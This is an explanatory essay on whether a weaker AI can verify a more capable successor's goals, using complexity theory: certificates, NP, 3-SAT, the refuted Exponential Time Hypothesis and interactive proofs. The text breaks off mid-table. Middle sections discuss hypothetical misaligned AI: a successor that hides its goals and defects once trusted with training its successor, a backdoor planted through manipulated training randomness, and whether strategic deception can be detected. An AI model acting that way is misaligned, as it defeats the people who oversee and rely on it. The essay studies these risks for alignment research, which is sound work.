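# Can a weaker verifier check a stronger AI system?

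## The question and the argument behind it

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. Some of its best-known theorems show that a party with modest computing power can check answers it could never have worked out itself, even when they come from a much more powerful party that it has no reason to trust. AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers intend, has a similar problem. AI companies expect to use AI systems to help judge newer and more capable ones, which may be dishonest.

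Suppose an AI system, the predecessor, runs much of a company's safety research and has helped to train a successor that knows more, writes better code and plans further ahead. The company is about to give the successor all of this work, including training the next model, and the predecessor must first decide whether the successor has the intended goals. The predecessor can question the successor, watch it work and read its weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. It cannot foresee everything the successor will do, because a system able to do that would already be about as capable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, describes the kind of trust this requires as confidence that a smarter agent will apply its intelligence to one's own goals, without a precise prediction of its actions. The overview compares the difficulty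 to helping a toddler. The helper has to be bigger in some sense to be of use, so the toddler makes a poor supervisor.

Parts of the case already exist. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, the company's AI model, had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging as of May 2026. People still chose most of the goals, and no system yet designed and developed its successor alone. Favaro and Clark also consider a future in which today's rare misalignment compounds as models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". The safety research group Redwood Research sets out a plan in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* for AI systems to do virtually all the work of developing aligned successors, and to help determine whether to build and defer to more capable ones. Redwood Research describes this as open-ended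 work whose results people cannot check effectively. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that the leading companies' plans rest partly on models supervising themselves. He thinks this could work but knows of no strong argument that it will. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the field lacks even clear frameworks for thinking about where AI that builds better AI is likely to lead.

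### Verifiers, provers and a Sudoku

In complexity theory, the verifier is the party that checks a claim. Theorists assume it is honest but limited in computing power. The prover is the more powerful party that tries to convince the verifier that the claim is true, and it may lie.

Suppose a prover claims that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution and sends a filled-in grid to a verifier. The verifier has the printed puzzle and knows the rules, which say that every row, column and 3×3 box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. The rules and the printed clues form the specification, the precise statement of what the verifier is to check. The verifier compares the grid with the clues and goes through 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes, which takes 243 readings of a cell. Finding the grid can take far more work. The sparsest puzzles with a single solution have 17 clues, which leaves 64 empty cells and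 9⁶⁴ (about 10⁶¹) ways to fill them, though good solving methods skip nearly all of these. The filled-in grid is a certificate, a piece of evidence that lets a verifier confirm a claim quickly.

Completeness is the guarantee that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. It holds here because a prover who has a solution can simply send it. Soundness is the guarantee that the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. If the puzzle has no solution, then every grid the prover could send repeats a digit somewhere or alters a clue, and the verifier will find the fault. For Sudoku the chance of a mistake is zero. Many stronger proof systems let the verifier make random choices, and then both guarantees become statements about probability. A common textbook version runs:

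- Completeness: if the claim is true, there is a prover that makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, then for every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The exact thresholds matter little, since repeating the procedure can make the error as small as needed. The phrase "for every prover" is what matters for AI, because it means the soundness guarantee does not depend on an estimate of how clever or well-meaning the prover is, which a predecessor lacks. The guarantee does depend on the specification, so a verifier that has copied one clue wrongly will certify the solution to a different puzzle, and checking the rows and columns more carefully will not reveal the mistake.

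"Quickly" also has a technical meaning. Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that theorists generally call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it needs is at most some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n or n². They call a method inefficient if it takes exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. When n is 1,000, n² is a million, while 2ⁿ is a number with 302 digits. Aaronson's example is mathematical proof. Checking one candidate proof is fast, but a computer that searched for a proof 1,000 symbols long by trying every string of that length would not finish before the universe decayed into black holes and radiation.

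Treating every polynomial-time method as efficient is crude, because a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps qualifies but is useless in practice. Aaronson defends this dividing line by arguing that it has matched practical experience often enough. Checking a completed Sudoku with N rows and N columns takes about 3N² readings, which is polynomial. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving such puzzles. The question of whether one exists is equivalent to P versus NP, which remains open.

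### What "weaker" can mean

A predecessor might be weaker than its successor because it has less computation, less knowledge or less insight. Each of these weaknesses calls for a different remedy, and the theorems mainly address the lack of computation.

When the verifier is weaker only in having less computation, it knows the rules and the puzzle as well as the prover does, and with enough time it could do everything the prover does. The classical theorems usually give the prover unlimited computing power and the verifier polynomial time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies a version closer to real AI systems, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in much less.

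A verifier can also be weaker because it knows less than the system it checks. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example in his 2022 essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in a model's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. If a malicious AI writes training code that manipulates the source of randomness, an evaluator who does not know about this attack will approve the code. More time may not help much, because the evaluator has no reason to look for the fact they are missing.

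A verifier with less insight may have the time and the facts but still fail to see which facts matter. It might follow every line of an argument that a training method is safe and never notice that the argument defines harm too narrowly. Formal certificates help with part of this problem. A program can check a mathematical proof without any insight into why it works, because it only tests whether each step follows the rules. But somebody still has to judge whether the proved statement means what people wanted it to mean, because a rule-following program can't.

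A successor will probably be ahead in all three respects at once. However, the verifier assumed in the theorems is stronger than any AI judge in one respect. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), classical theory models the verifier as an algorithm that executes every check exactly. A language model that reads through a Sudoku grid can miscount. It can avoid this by writing and running a short program, but only where the check reduces to a program, and deciding whether a research plan is honest does not obviously do so.

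### An output, a computation and a goal

The thing being checked matters as much as the verifier's strength. The simplest case is a single output, such as a Sudoku grid or a written proof, because the verifier can examine it without considering where it came from. If a grid's rows, columns and boxes are all correct, the solution is correct even if its source is dishonest.

A claim about a computation says that a given program, run on a given input, produces a given result. Much of the theory deals with such claims, because a weak verifier lacks the computing power to rerun the program. Chen and colleagues stress that the classical results assume the computation has a well-defined mathematical form, as a neural network with fixed weights does. In principle, a successor could prove to its predecessor that these weights, given this prompt, produce this reply. The proof would rule out a swapped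 model or an altered message, but it would not show that the reply was true, since a network can produce a false reply without any error in the arithmetic.

For a successor, the relevant sense of "goal" is a standing disposition that shows itself across many situations, including ones that have not come up yet. Outputs are evidence of that disposition, but sometimes weak evidence. Irving told Reed about Sparrow, a model that DeepMind trained around 2022, mainly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it on some poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems, while its factual answers stayed clean. Its good behaviour in one domain had not carried over to another, and no deceit was involved. This is one anecdote about a model far weaker than current ones.

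A capable successor with the wrong goals would also have a motive to hide them. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a simulated researcher that plans to carry out its six-month tasks safely and then defect once it is given responsibility for creating the next successor. All the work it delivered before then could be sound and pass inspection. The post expresses hope that such a plan might be detectable inside the system. Detecting it would provide evidence about the researcher's disposition that inspecting its finished work cannot.

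### Four premises

To get from the theorems to a certified successor, one needs an argument of roughly this form:

1. Checking an answer can take far less power than finding it.
2. Someone can state precisely what it means for the successor to have the intended goals.
3. If that statement is true, someone can produce evidence for it that the predecessor can afford to check.
4. No false statement can pass the check, even if the successor tries to deceive.

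If all four hold, the predecessor can demand the evidence, check it, and hand over the work only if the check succeeds.

Premise 1 has the most support, but on its own it implies nothing about goals. The word "can" matters in it because checking is not always easier than doing the work. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists Sudoku among the tasks that are trivial to check, and the addition of two 900-digit numbers among those where checking often takes as much work as doing the task. It also includes a case where checking is harder than proposing. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general. A successor's claim to have good goals looks uncomfortably like the diet, because it is short and concerns what will happen over a long time in varied conditions.

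For Sudoku, premise 2 takes one sentence of rules and a list of clues. Nobody has a comparable statement of what developers intend. Chen and colleagues discuss a milder form of this problem, a long legal contract whose correctness depends on human judgment. They treat that judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that a protocol can query without seeing how it works. Developers could also try to prove a narrower claim, such as that the successor never switches off its own monitoring, but the proof would not cover the rest of the successor's conduct.

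Premise 3 combines completeness with a limit on the resources needed, and it can fail even when the statement is precise and true. The Sudoku example shows why. A filled-in grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, but not that it has only one, because that is a claim about all the other grids. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works for every such claim on enlarged puzzles. "The successor would never act against the intended goals" has the same form, so a well-meaning successor might be unable to prove that it is well-meaning. The predecessor could still act as a conservative checker, a verifier that rejects whatever it cannot confirm, including some good cases. This is acceptable if developers can keep building candidates until one passes, but if no useful candidate ever passes, the check is worthless, even though it is safe.

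Premise 4, soundness, deliberately sets a high standard. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), which allows the weak verifier to be a person or a weaker AI model, justifies this by arguing that oversight is especially important when nobody knows whether any of the AI models can be trusted. Redwood Research instead mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming, meaning an AI's deliberate pursuit of hidden aims. That makes the remaining problem easier to discuss, but it takes for granted much of what a sound certificate would have to establish.

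Most of the open dispute in alignment research concerns a loose, everyday form of premise 1. Leike gives "evaluation is easier than generation" as one of five reasons for optimism, but grants exceptions such as handwritten signatures, encrypted files and inputs an adversary has designed to mislead. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth attributes an even stronger belief that checking is easy to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Wentworth rejects both that belief and the broad confidence in delegation that follows from it. Leike's claim, however, is about pieces of alignment research, which are outputs. Even if he is right about those, a predecessor judging a successor's goals still needs the other three premises to hold.

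## Short certificates and whether checking is easier than finding

Complexity theorists mostly study decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about an input, such as "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" They use two classes of these problems to state exactly what it would mean for checking to be easier than finding. In the definitions of both classes, n is the length of the input.

- P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm answers correctly on every input within c·nᵏ steps, where c and k are fixed numbers.
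- NP is the class of decision problems that have a polynomial-time checker. The checker reads the input together with a proposed certificate, whose length is at most polynomial in n. If the true answer is yes, at least one certificate makes the checker accept. If the true answer is no, the checker rejects every certificate.

The checker must be complete and sound, with no chance of error. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", a name that comes from an older, equivalent definition, which Poremba and Bun (2026) teach alongside this one in *BU CS 332*. The older definition uses an imaginary machine that can branch at every step and answers yes if any branch accepts within the time limit. A certificate is in effect a list of the choices that lead to an accepting branch.

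Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem quickly on its own can ignore the certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable certificates can also be solved quickly. The definition of NP requires certificates only for "yes" answers.

### A formula with 100 variables

The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes every clause true. Take these three clauses:

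(a or not-b or c) and (not-a or b or d) and (b or not-c or not-d)

Setting a and b to true and c and d to false satisfies the formula, because a satisfies the first clause and b satisfies the other two. Those four values are the certificate. Changing b to false makes the second clause false, and a checker would detect this when it evaluated that clause.

For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, a checker reads each clause and looks up at most 1,290 values, which takes a laptop microseconds. Someone with no certificate could try every assignment, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion a second, this would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

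A program can avoid trying all 2ⁿ assignments, though. Any satisfying assignment must make at least one part of the first clause true, so the program can split the search into three cases: the first part is true; the first is false and the second is true; or the first two are false and the third is true. These cases leave n−1, n−2 and n−3 variables to set. If T(n) is the maximum number of cases the search can produce, then T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3), which grows like 1.84ⁿ. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 refinement by Monien and Speckenmeyer that lowers the base to the golden ratio, about 1.618. For 100 variables, that is roughly 8 × 10²⁰ cases, which would take about 25,000 years at a billion cases a second.

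Practical solvers are much faster still. When two parts of a clause are false, the third must be true, and setting it often forces other values. If those values conflict, the solver can rule out an enormous number of assignments at once. A modern solver usually solves a 100-variable formula in well under a second. It can still get stuck on larger formulas, but the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments that the most naive method might try greatly overstate the gap between checking this formula and solving it.

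3-SAT matters beyond logic because it is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example of an NP-complete problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. Tens of thousands of other problems are also NP-complete, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none do.

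### What theorists have proved and what they assume

P versus NP was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow's post appeared. Theorists have proved that some problems need exponential time, but they have not proved it for any problem in NP. The belief that finding a 3-SAT solution is harder than checking one therefore rests on indirect reasons. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists the main ones. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed. The blogger finds it more persuasive that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

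A close relative of P versus NP was settled in November. It concerns polynomials instead of yes-or-no questions, and circuits that can only add and multiply. The permanent of an n×n table of numbers is found by taking every way to pick one entry from each row and column, multiplying the picked entries, and adding up the products. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half the terms, but it has a fast algorithm. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic proved circuits for the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in n. This does not settle P versus NP, and Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In the same week, OpenAI proved that no method can multiply two n×n matrices in substantially fewer than n^(9/4) steps. Scott Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected any such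 bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

The answer to P versus NP matters little to a predecessor, because the 430-clause check is fast and sound either way. If P equals NP and there is a practical algorithm for finding certificates, the predecessor can find them itself and needs the successor less. Fortnow also points out that the mathematical answer could differ from what is possible in practice. An algorithm that proved P = NP might be too slow to run, and even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on every problem people care about.

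### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT. Many theorists have worked with a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ time, where n here is the number of variables. If ETH is true, the time needed to solve the hardest formulas multiplies by a constant factor with each added variable, while the time needed to check a solution grows only in proportion to the number of clauses.

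In October 2026, AI models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's model independently reached a similar result. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether any exist. Simpler proofs followed within weeks, including an 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, reported in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore constructions, but say the main ideas were their own.

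The disproof means that for every ε > 0, however small, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2ᵋⁿ, multiplied by a polynomial whose size and degree may depend on ε. No fixed c can survive that. OpenAI's running time, which Fortnow gives in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is a polynomial times 2 to the power

O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The fraction multiplying n, log log n / √(log n), approaches zero slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when n is 65,536 and is still one half when n is 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. The O notation also omits a constant factor.

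The theorem therefore changes the gap in the limit, but not at any size that will arise in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider of TU Wien uses OpenAI's own parameters to calculate where the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. He finds that the version achieving the bound above searches exhaustively on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does so below 2^(10¹⁰) variables. No computer could store a formula large enough for either version to save any work. For the 100-variable example, the 1985 algorithm is still much better.

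The result is also narrower than its name suggests. Fortnow notes that it gives no faster algorithm for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, whose best known algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿᐟ² and 2ⁿ steps. Both problems translate into 3-SAT, but the translation adds so many variables that the saving disappears. Other hardness results that relied on ETH have lost their support, though they may still be true. For example, ETH implied that trying all groups of k people is essentially the best way to find k people who are all friends with each other.

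The episode is a warning for anyone planning to certify an AI. AI models disproved a hardness assumption that experts had built on for 27 years. Checking a satisfying assignment does not depend on that assumption, because the checker rejects a bad assignment however it was found. A certificate that is safe only if forging one is too hard would be more vulnerable, especially when the potential forger is better at mathematics than the people who made the assumption.

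### Wentworth's objection

Suppose that P ≠ NP and that the gap is as large in practice as anyone could want. John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this would still say little about whether checking is easier than finding across the board. His argument goes as follows:

1. People who know some complexity theory believe that checking is generally easier, because it is easier to check a solution to some equations than to find one, or to check a password than to guess it.
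2. These problems are all in NP.
3. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.
4. So the belief comes from a sample selected for easy checking, and it gives no reason to expect easy checking elsewhere.

Complexity theory shows that many important problems have short certificates, but it doesn't show that a new problem, such as whether a successor AI has the intended goals, will be one of them. Problems in NP are by definition those whose "yes" answers have short certificates that can be checked quickly, so studying only those problems can't show that checking is easy in general.

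Wentworth then gives a case where finding is easier than checking, the reverse of the usual order. Writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, is trivial, since a program that just prints "hello" does so. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite of H's answer. When D is given its own text, it loops forever if H's answer is that it halts, and halts if H's answer is that it loops forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

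Several readers objected that "generate" means different things in the two halves of the argument. In NP, someone has to find a satisfying assignment for a given formula, whereas in the halting example they may pick any program. The example also gives the checker no certificate. Computer Things, a programming newsletter, points out that the number of steps a program takes to halt can serve as one, because the checker can run the program for that many steps and see whether it has stopped. This check is instant for a program that prints "hello", but it doesn't put the halting problem in NP, because some short programs take an enormous number of steps to halt.

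Another example from the comments is the semiprime, a product of two primes. Making one is easy, since it only takes multiplying two primes, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633. Recognising a large semiprime from the number alone is very hard, because the obvious way is to factor it. If the maker also supplies the two primes, checking is easy. So making an object with a property, recognising the property without an explanation, and checking an explanation can differ enormously in difficulty, and "verification" may refer to either of the last two.

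A predecessor would like its successor to come with an explanation it can check. A person who writes a program that obviously halts can explain why it halts. Training, however, adjusts a network's weights until its behaviour scores well, without producing an argument that the network has the intended goals. The trained network is therefore closer to a semiprime given without its factors. Someone would have to construct the argument afterwards, and the successor itself might be best placed to do so.

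In a related exchange, one commenter claimed that most real-world problems lie outside NP, and gave the example of finding the fridge that best serves one's own long-term values. Nobody knows how to write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when a given fridge is the best one. Another commenter replied that choosing a fridge becomes a computational problem only once someone specifies what counts as best. Given a quick way to score each fridge, a shopper could score them all and pick the best, and the problem would be in P. More computing power for the checker would not supply the missing specification.

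### Asking for a clearer answer

The most developed reply to Wentworth in the comments starts from everyday experience instead of NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, the commenter argues, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. The commenter compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. If someone delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, checking it takes precise instruments and perhaps some philosophical work on what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. They can ask for a program that more clearly halts instead of settling whether this one does.

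This is conservative checking, and it largely answers the halting example. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a customer who is free to reject good programs can use a much weaker one.

A defender of Wentworth's post replied that the difficulty comes from adversaries more than from borderline cases. An adversary would look for a case that fools both the checker and the checker's owner, rather than one that looks doubtful, so nobody would think of sending it back. The defender also argued that people find reviewing easier than writing only because reviewers do not have to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one error carried a death sentence.

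The first commenter also argued that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat, and that other AI systems can help with the catching. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but it is usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. The commenter asked for an example of a hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has reported it. The defender answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of them is very weak evidence. This is a fair worry, but the first commenter replied that software offers a way around it, because someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. The commenter had also looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly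 quickly once someone pointed them out.

These points support using AI critics to find faults, but they are weaker support for a certificate, as a third commenter observed. Confirming a reported fault is different from confirming that no faults remain, and fixing reported faults one after another does not by itself make the answer "this does what you want" trustworthy. A meaningful chance of being caught is a reasonable standard for routine work, where the employer can dismiss a cheat and redo the job, but it is a poor standard for a decision to hand over all further research, because afterwards there may be nobody able to dismiss the cheat or redo the work.

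Asking again after a rejection can increase the chance of accepting a bad candidate if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad candidates, and a developer keeps submitting bad candidates until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An adversary that learns from each rejection would have a higher chance. With a perfectly sound checker, extra attempts take time but never let a bad candidate through.

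So the reply works if a sound rule decides what counts as clear, but not if the checker relies on an impression. Such rules are easy to write for halting. One accepts a program only if it has no loops and no recursive calls (places where a piece of code calls itself), so it runs through a finite list of simple instructions and stops. Even an adversary who knows this rule can't get a non-halting program accepted, because every program that satisfies it halts. Another rule runs the program for a million steps and accepts it if it has stopped by then. Both rules reject many programs that do halt.

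### One property is enough

The argument resumed in the comments on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Commenters disputed its description of Paul Christiano's views, and Christiano did not reply there. One commenter objected that "checking is easier than finding" only compares the two tasks and does not imply that checking is easy, and said that Christiano held the same view. By this reasoning, a buyer who may never notice some of a refrigerator's flaws still has no reason to build one from scratch, unless building a better one would be easier than noticing the flaws.

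The same commenter thought the case for delegating safety work to AI didn't require any strong belief about checking. Suppose developers have AIs twice as smart as they are and must align AIs four times as smart. If they failed to align the first group, more research by humans alone probably won't save them. If they succeeded, they are surely better off with that group's help. This is a decent argument for accepting the help, but it compares two ways of proceeding that could both end with a misaligned successor. A predecessor therefore can't use it as evidence that a particular successor is safe.

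Another critic accused Wentworth of sliding from a modest claim, that some properties are hard to check, to a bold one, that most or all important properties are. Wentworth replied that he didn't need the bold claim. If even one property of a system is both necessary for people to survive it and hard to check, then that property blocks people from outsourcing the system's alignment. He offered three candidates:

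- whether the system is strategically deceptive;
- whether it builds a child AI;
- whether its notions of "human" or "dead" extend to new situations in the way that people's notions do.

As a point about certificates, this is hard to dispute. "The successor is safe" is a claim that many things are all true, and a certificate for nine out of ten of them does not cover the tenth. An adversary needs only one gap and would presumably choose one that nobody can check. The critic answered that strategic deception is a large set of features, some of which people can check for. Finding the simpler kinds, the critic said, would be evidence about what a training process tends to produce, and developers could then change the process or stop. A third participant guessed that the critic gave selection against deceptive systems a better than 30% chance of working and that Wentworth gave it less than 5%.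 The critic then conceded that, with current understanding, the chance was "pretty low". By the end, the critic and Wentworth disagreed mostly about how useful partial evidence would be, and neither was describing anything close to soundness.

### What a conservative checker needs

Wentworth's point is not decisive, because a checker can sometimes replace the hard property with a stricter one that is easy to check. For example, no program can decide in general whether other programs halt, but a quick scan of a program's text can show that it contains no loops or recursive calls, and any such program halts. Many websites do something similar with user comments. Working out whether an arbitrary piece of web code is harmless is hard, so these sites accept only a simple formatting language that cannot express the dangerous things. Users lose some freedom as a result, but the site no longer has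 to judge the hard cases.

Let G be the set of candidate successors that have the intended goals, and let A be the set that the checker accepts. Soundness requires every candidate in A to be in G. To be useful, the checker must also accept at least one candidate that is capable enough to be worth deploying, and developers must be able to build that candidate and produce the evidence the checker requires. A can leave out most of G. These requirements are much weaker than those in Wentworth's halting example, and neither Turing's theorem nor the selected sample behind NP rules out meeting them.

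It is still a lot to ask. The loop-free rule works because anyone can prove in a few lines that a loop-free program halts, and because many loop-free programs are useful. For AI systems, being easy to certify conflicts with being useful. A program that can only print "hello" would be easy to certify as harmless, but it couldn't run a research programme.

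## Interactive proofs: how questions extend a weak verifier's reach

A satisfying assignment is a certificate that a formula has a solution, but there is no obvious certificate that a formula has none. For the formula with 100 variables, a prover could write out all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments and mark a false clause in each, but no verifier could read a list that long.

László Babai's *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990) illustrates the problem with a fable. King Arthur orders the magician Merlin to marry 150 knights to 150 ladies so that the partners in every couple like each other. Merlin sees that this is impossible and draws all 150! ways to pair them, highlighting a flaw in each, but Arthur suspects that Merlin has overlooked a case and sends him away. Merlin then finds 79 knights who between them are interested in only 78 ladies, a much shorter proof that Arthur can check quickly.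 Next, Arthur wants a seating plan for the Round Table in which all neighbours will sit in peace. This is also impossible, but Merlin can find no short proof and ends up imprisoned in a cave.

The seating problem is NP-complete, so if every impossible seating problem had a short proof of impossibility, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Most theorists doubt that such proofs always exist. Their conjecture, called NP ≠ coNP, is unproven, and proving it would also show that P ≠ NP.

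In the mid-1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and independently Babai, proposed a different kind of proof, called an interactive proof. The verifier can toss coins, ask the prover questions and choose later ones based on the answers, but it has a small chance of error. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers can be proved this way to a polynomial-time verifier.

### Which graph was it?

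A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are not isomorphic, even though both have six dots, six lines, and two lines at every dot.

If two graphs are isomorphic, the renaming is a certificate. If they are not, a prover could try to rule out every renaming, but there are n! of them for n dots. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP∗ = RE*, note that nobody knows whether non-isomorphism is in NP. They use it to explain how questions help:

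1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the dots of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover must answer which graph the verifier started from.
4. The verifier accepts the round if the answer is right.

An honest prover always succeeds with the hexagon and the triangles, because it only has to check whether the shuffled graph is in one piece. For large graphs, the prover may need far more computing power than the verifier has, but the right answer always exists.

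Suppose the prover is lying and the graphs are isomorphic, for instance two hexagons with different labels. Every shuffled copy is then equally likely to have come from either graph, so it contains no information about the coin flip. The prover is therefore right with probability exactly 1/2, however intelligent it is. Its chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new coin flip and a new shuffle, is 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

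The verifier must keep its coin tosses secret, since a prover that saw them would pass every time. The verifier also can't use a record of 20 right answers to convince anyone else, because a cheat could produce an identical record by writing both sides of the conversation. If a predecessor questioned its successor this way, the developers would have to trust that the predecessor had really tossed the coins.

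The prover's advantage in this example is smaller than theorists once thought. Babai later found an algorithm for deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic that runs in quasipolynomial time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow jokes about how hard Babai's proof is to read.

### The sum-check protocol

The graph protocol depends on a special feature of graphs, that shuffling hides where a copy came from. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced a far more general method, now known as the sum-check protocol. The original version checks the value of a permanent. Other theorists soon adapted it to check the number of satisfying assignments of a formula, so it can check the claim that no assignment works by checking that this number is zero.

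Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not-x₂ or x₃).

The formula has eight possible assignments. If x₂ is false, x₁ must be true and x₃ can be either. If x₂ is true, x₃ must be true and x₁ can be either. So four assignments satisfy the formula. A verifier could check all eight, but the same steps work when there are too many to check.

The first step is to turn the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and "and" becomes multiplication. "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is 0 only when x and y are both 0. The whole formula becomes

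g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)) · (1 − x₂(1 − x₃)).

When its inputs are zeros and ones, g is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not, so its eight values add up to the number of satisfying assignments, 4. g is also defined at numbers such as 5, which don't represent truth values, and the verifier will use its values there to catch cheating.

All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of 101. For example, 6, 107 and −95 all count as equal. The modulus has to be prime, and it has to be larger than 8 so that no two possible counts are treated as equal.

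Suppose an honest prover claims that the count is 4.

In round 1, the prover leaves x₁ as an unknown X and adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃. The two settings with x₂ = 0 contribute X each, and the two with x₂ = 1 contribute 0 and 1. The prover sends the total, 2X + 1. Its value at X = 0 is the number of satisfying assignments with x₁ false, and its value at X = 1 is the number with x₁ true. The verifier checks that 1 + 3 = 4. It then draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and sends it to the prover. At X = 5 the polynomial is 11, so the prover is now committed to the claim that the four values of g at x₁ = 5 add up to 11.

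**Round 2.** The prover leaves x₂ as the unknown, sums over x₃, and sends 4X² − 13X + 10. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 1, which add up to 11 as they should. The verifier draws 3, where the polynomial equals 36 − 39 + 10 = 7.

In round 3, only x₃ is left, and the prover sends the polynomial 14 − 21X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 14 and −7, which add up to 7. The verifier draws 10, where the polynomial equals −196, or 6 modulo 101.

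In the last step, the verifier checks the prover's implicit claim that g(5, 3, 10) = 6 by computing the value itself. The first bracket of g is 1 − (−4)(−2) = −7, and the second is 1 − 3(−9) = 28. Their product is −196, which equals 6 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

Each round replaces a claim about a sum with a claim about a sum half as long, until the claim is about a single value of g.

### Catching a false count

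Suppose instead that the prover claims there are five satisfying assignments. It can't send 2X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 4 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a different polynomial, and might choose 3X + 1, whose values are 1 and 4. If the verifier draws the same random numbers as before, the game could go like this:

| Round | True polynomial | Cheat's polynomial | Random number | True value there | Cheat's value there |
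|---|---|---|---|---|---|
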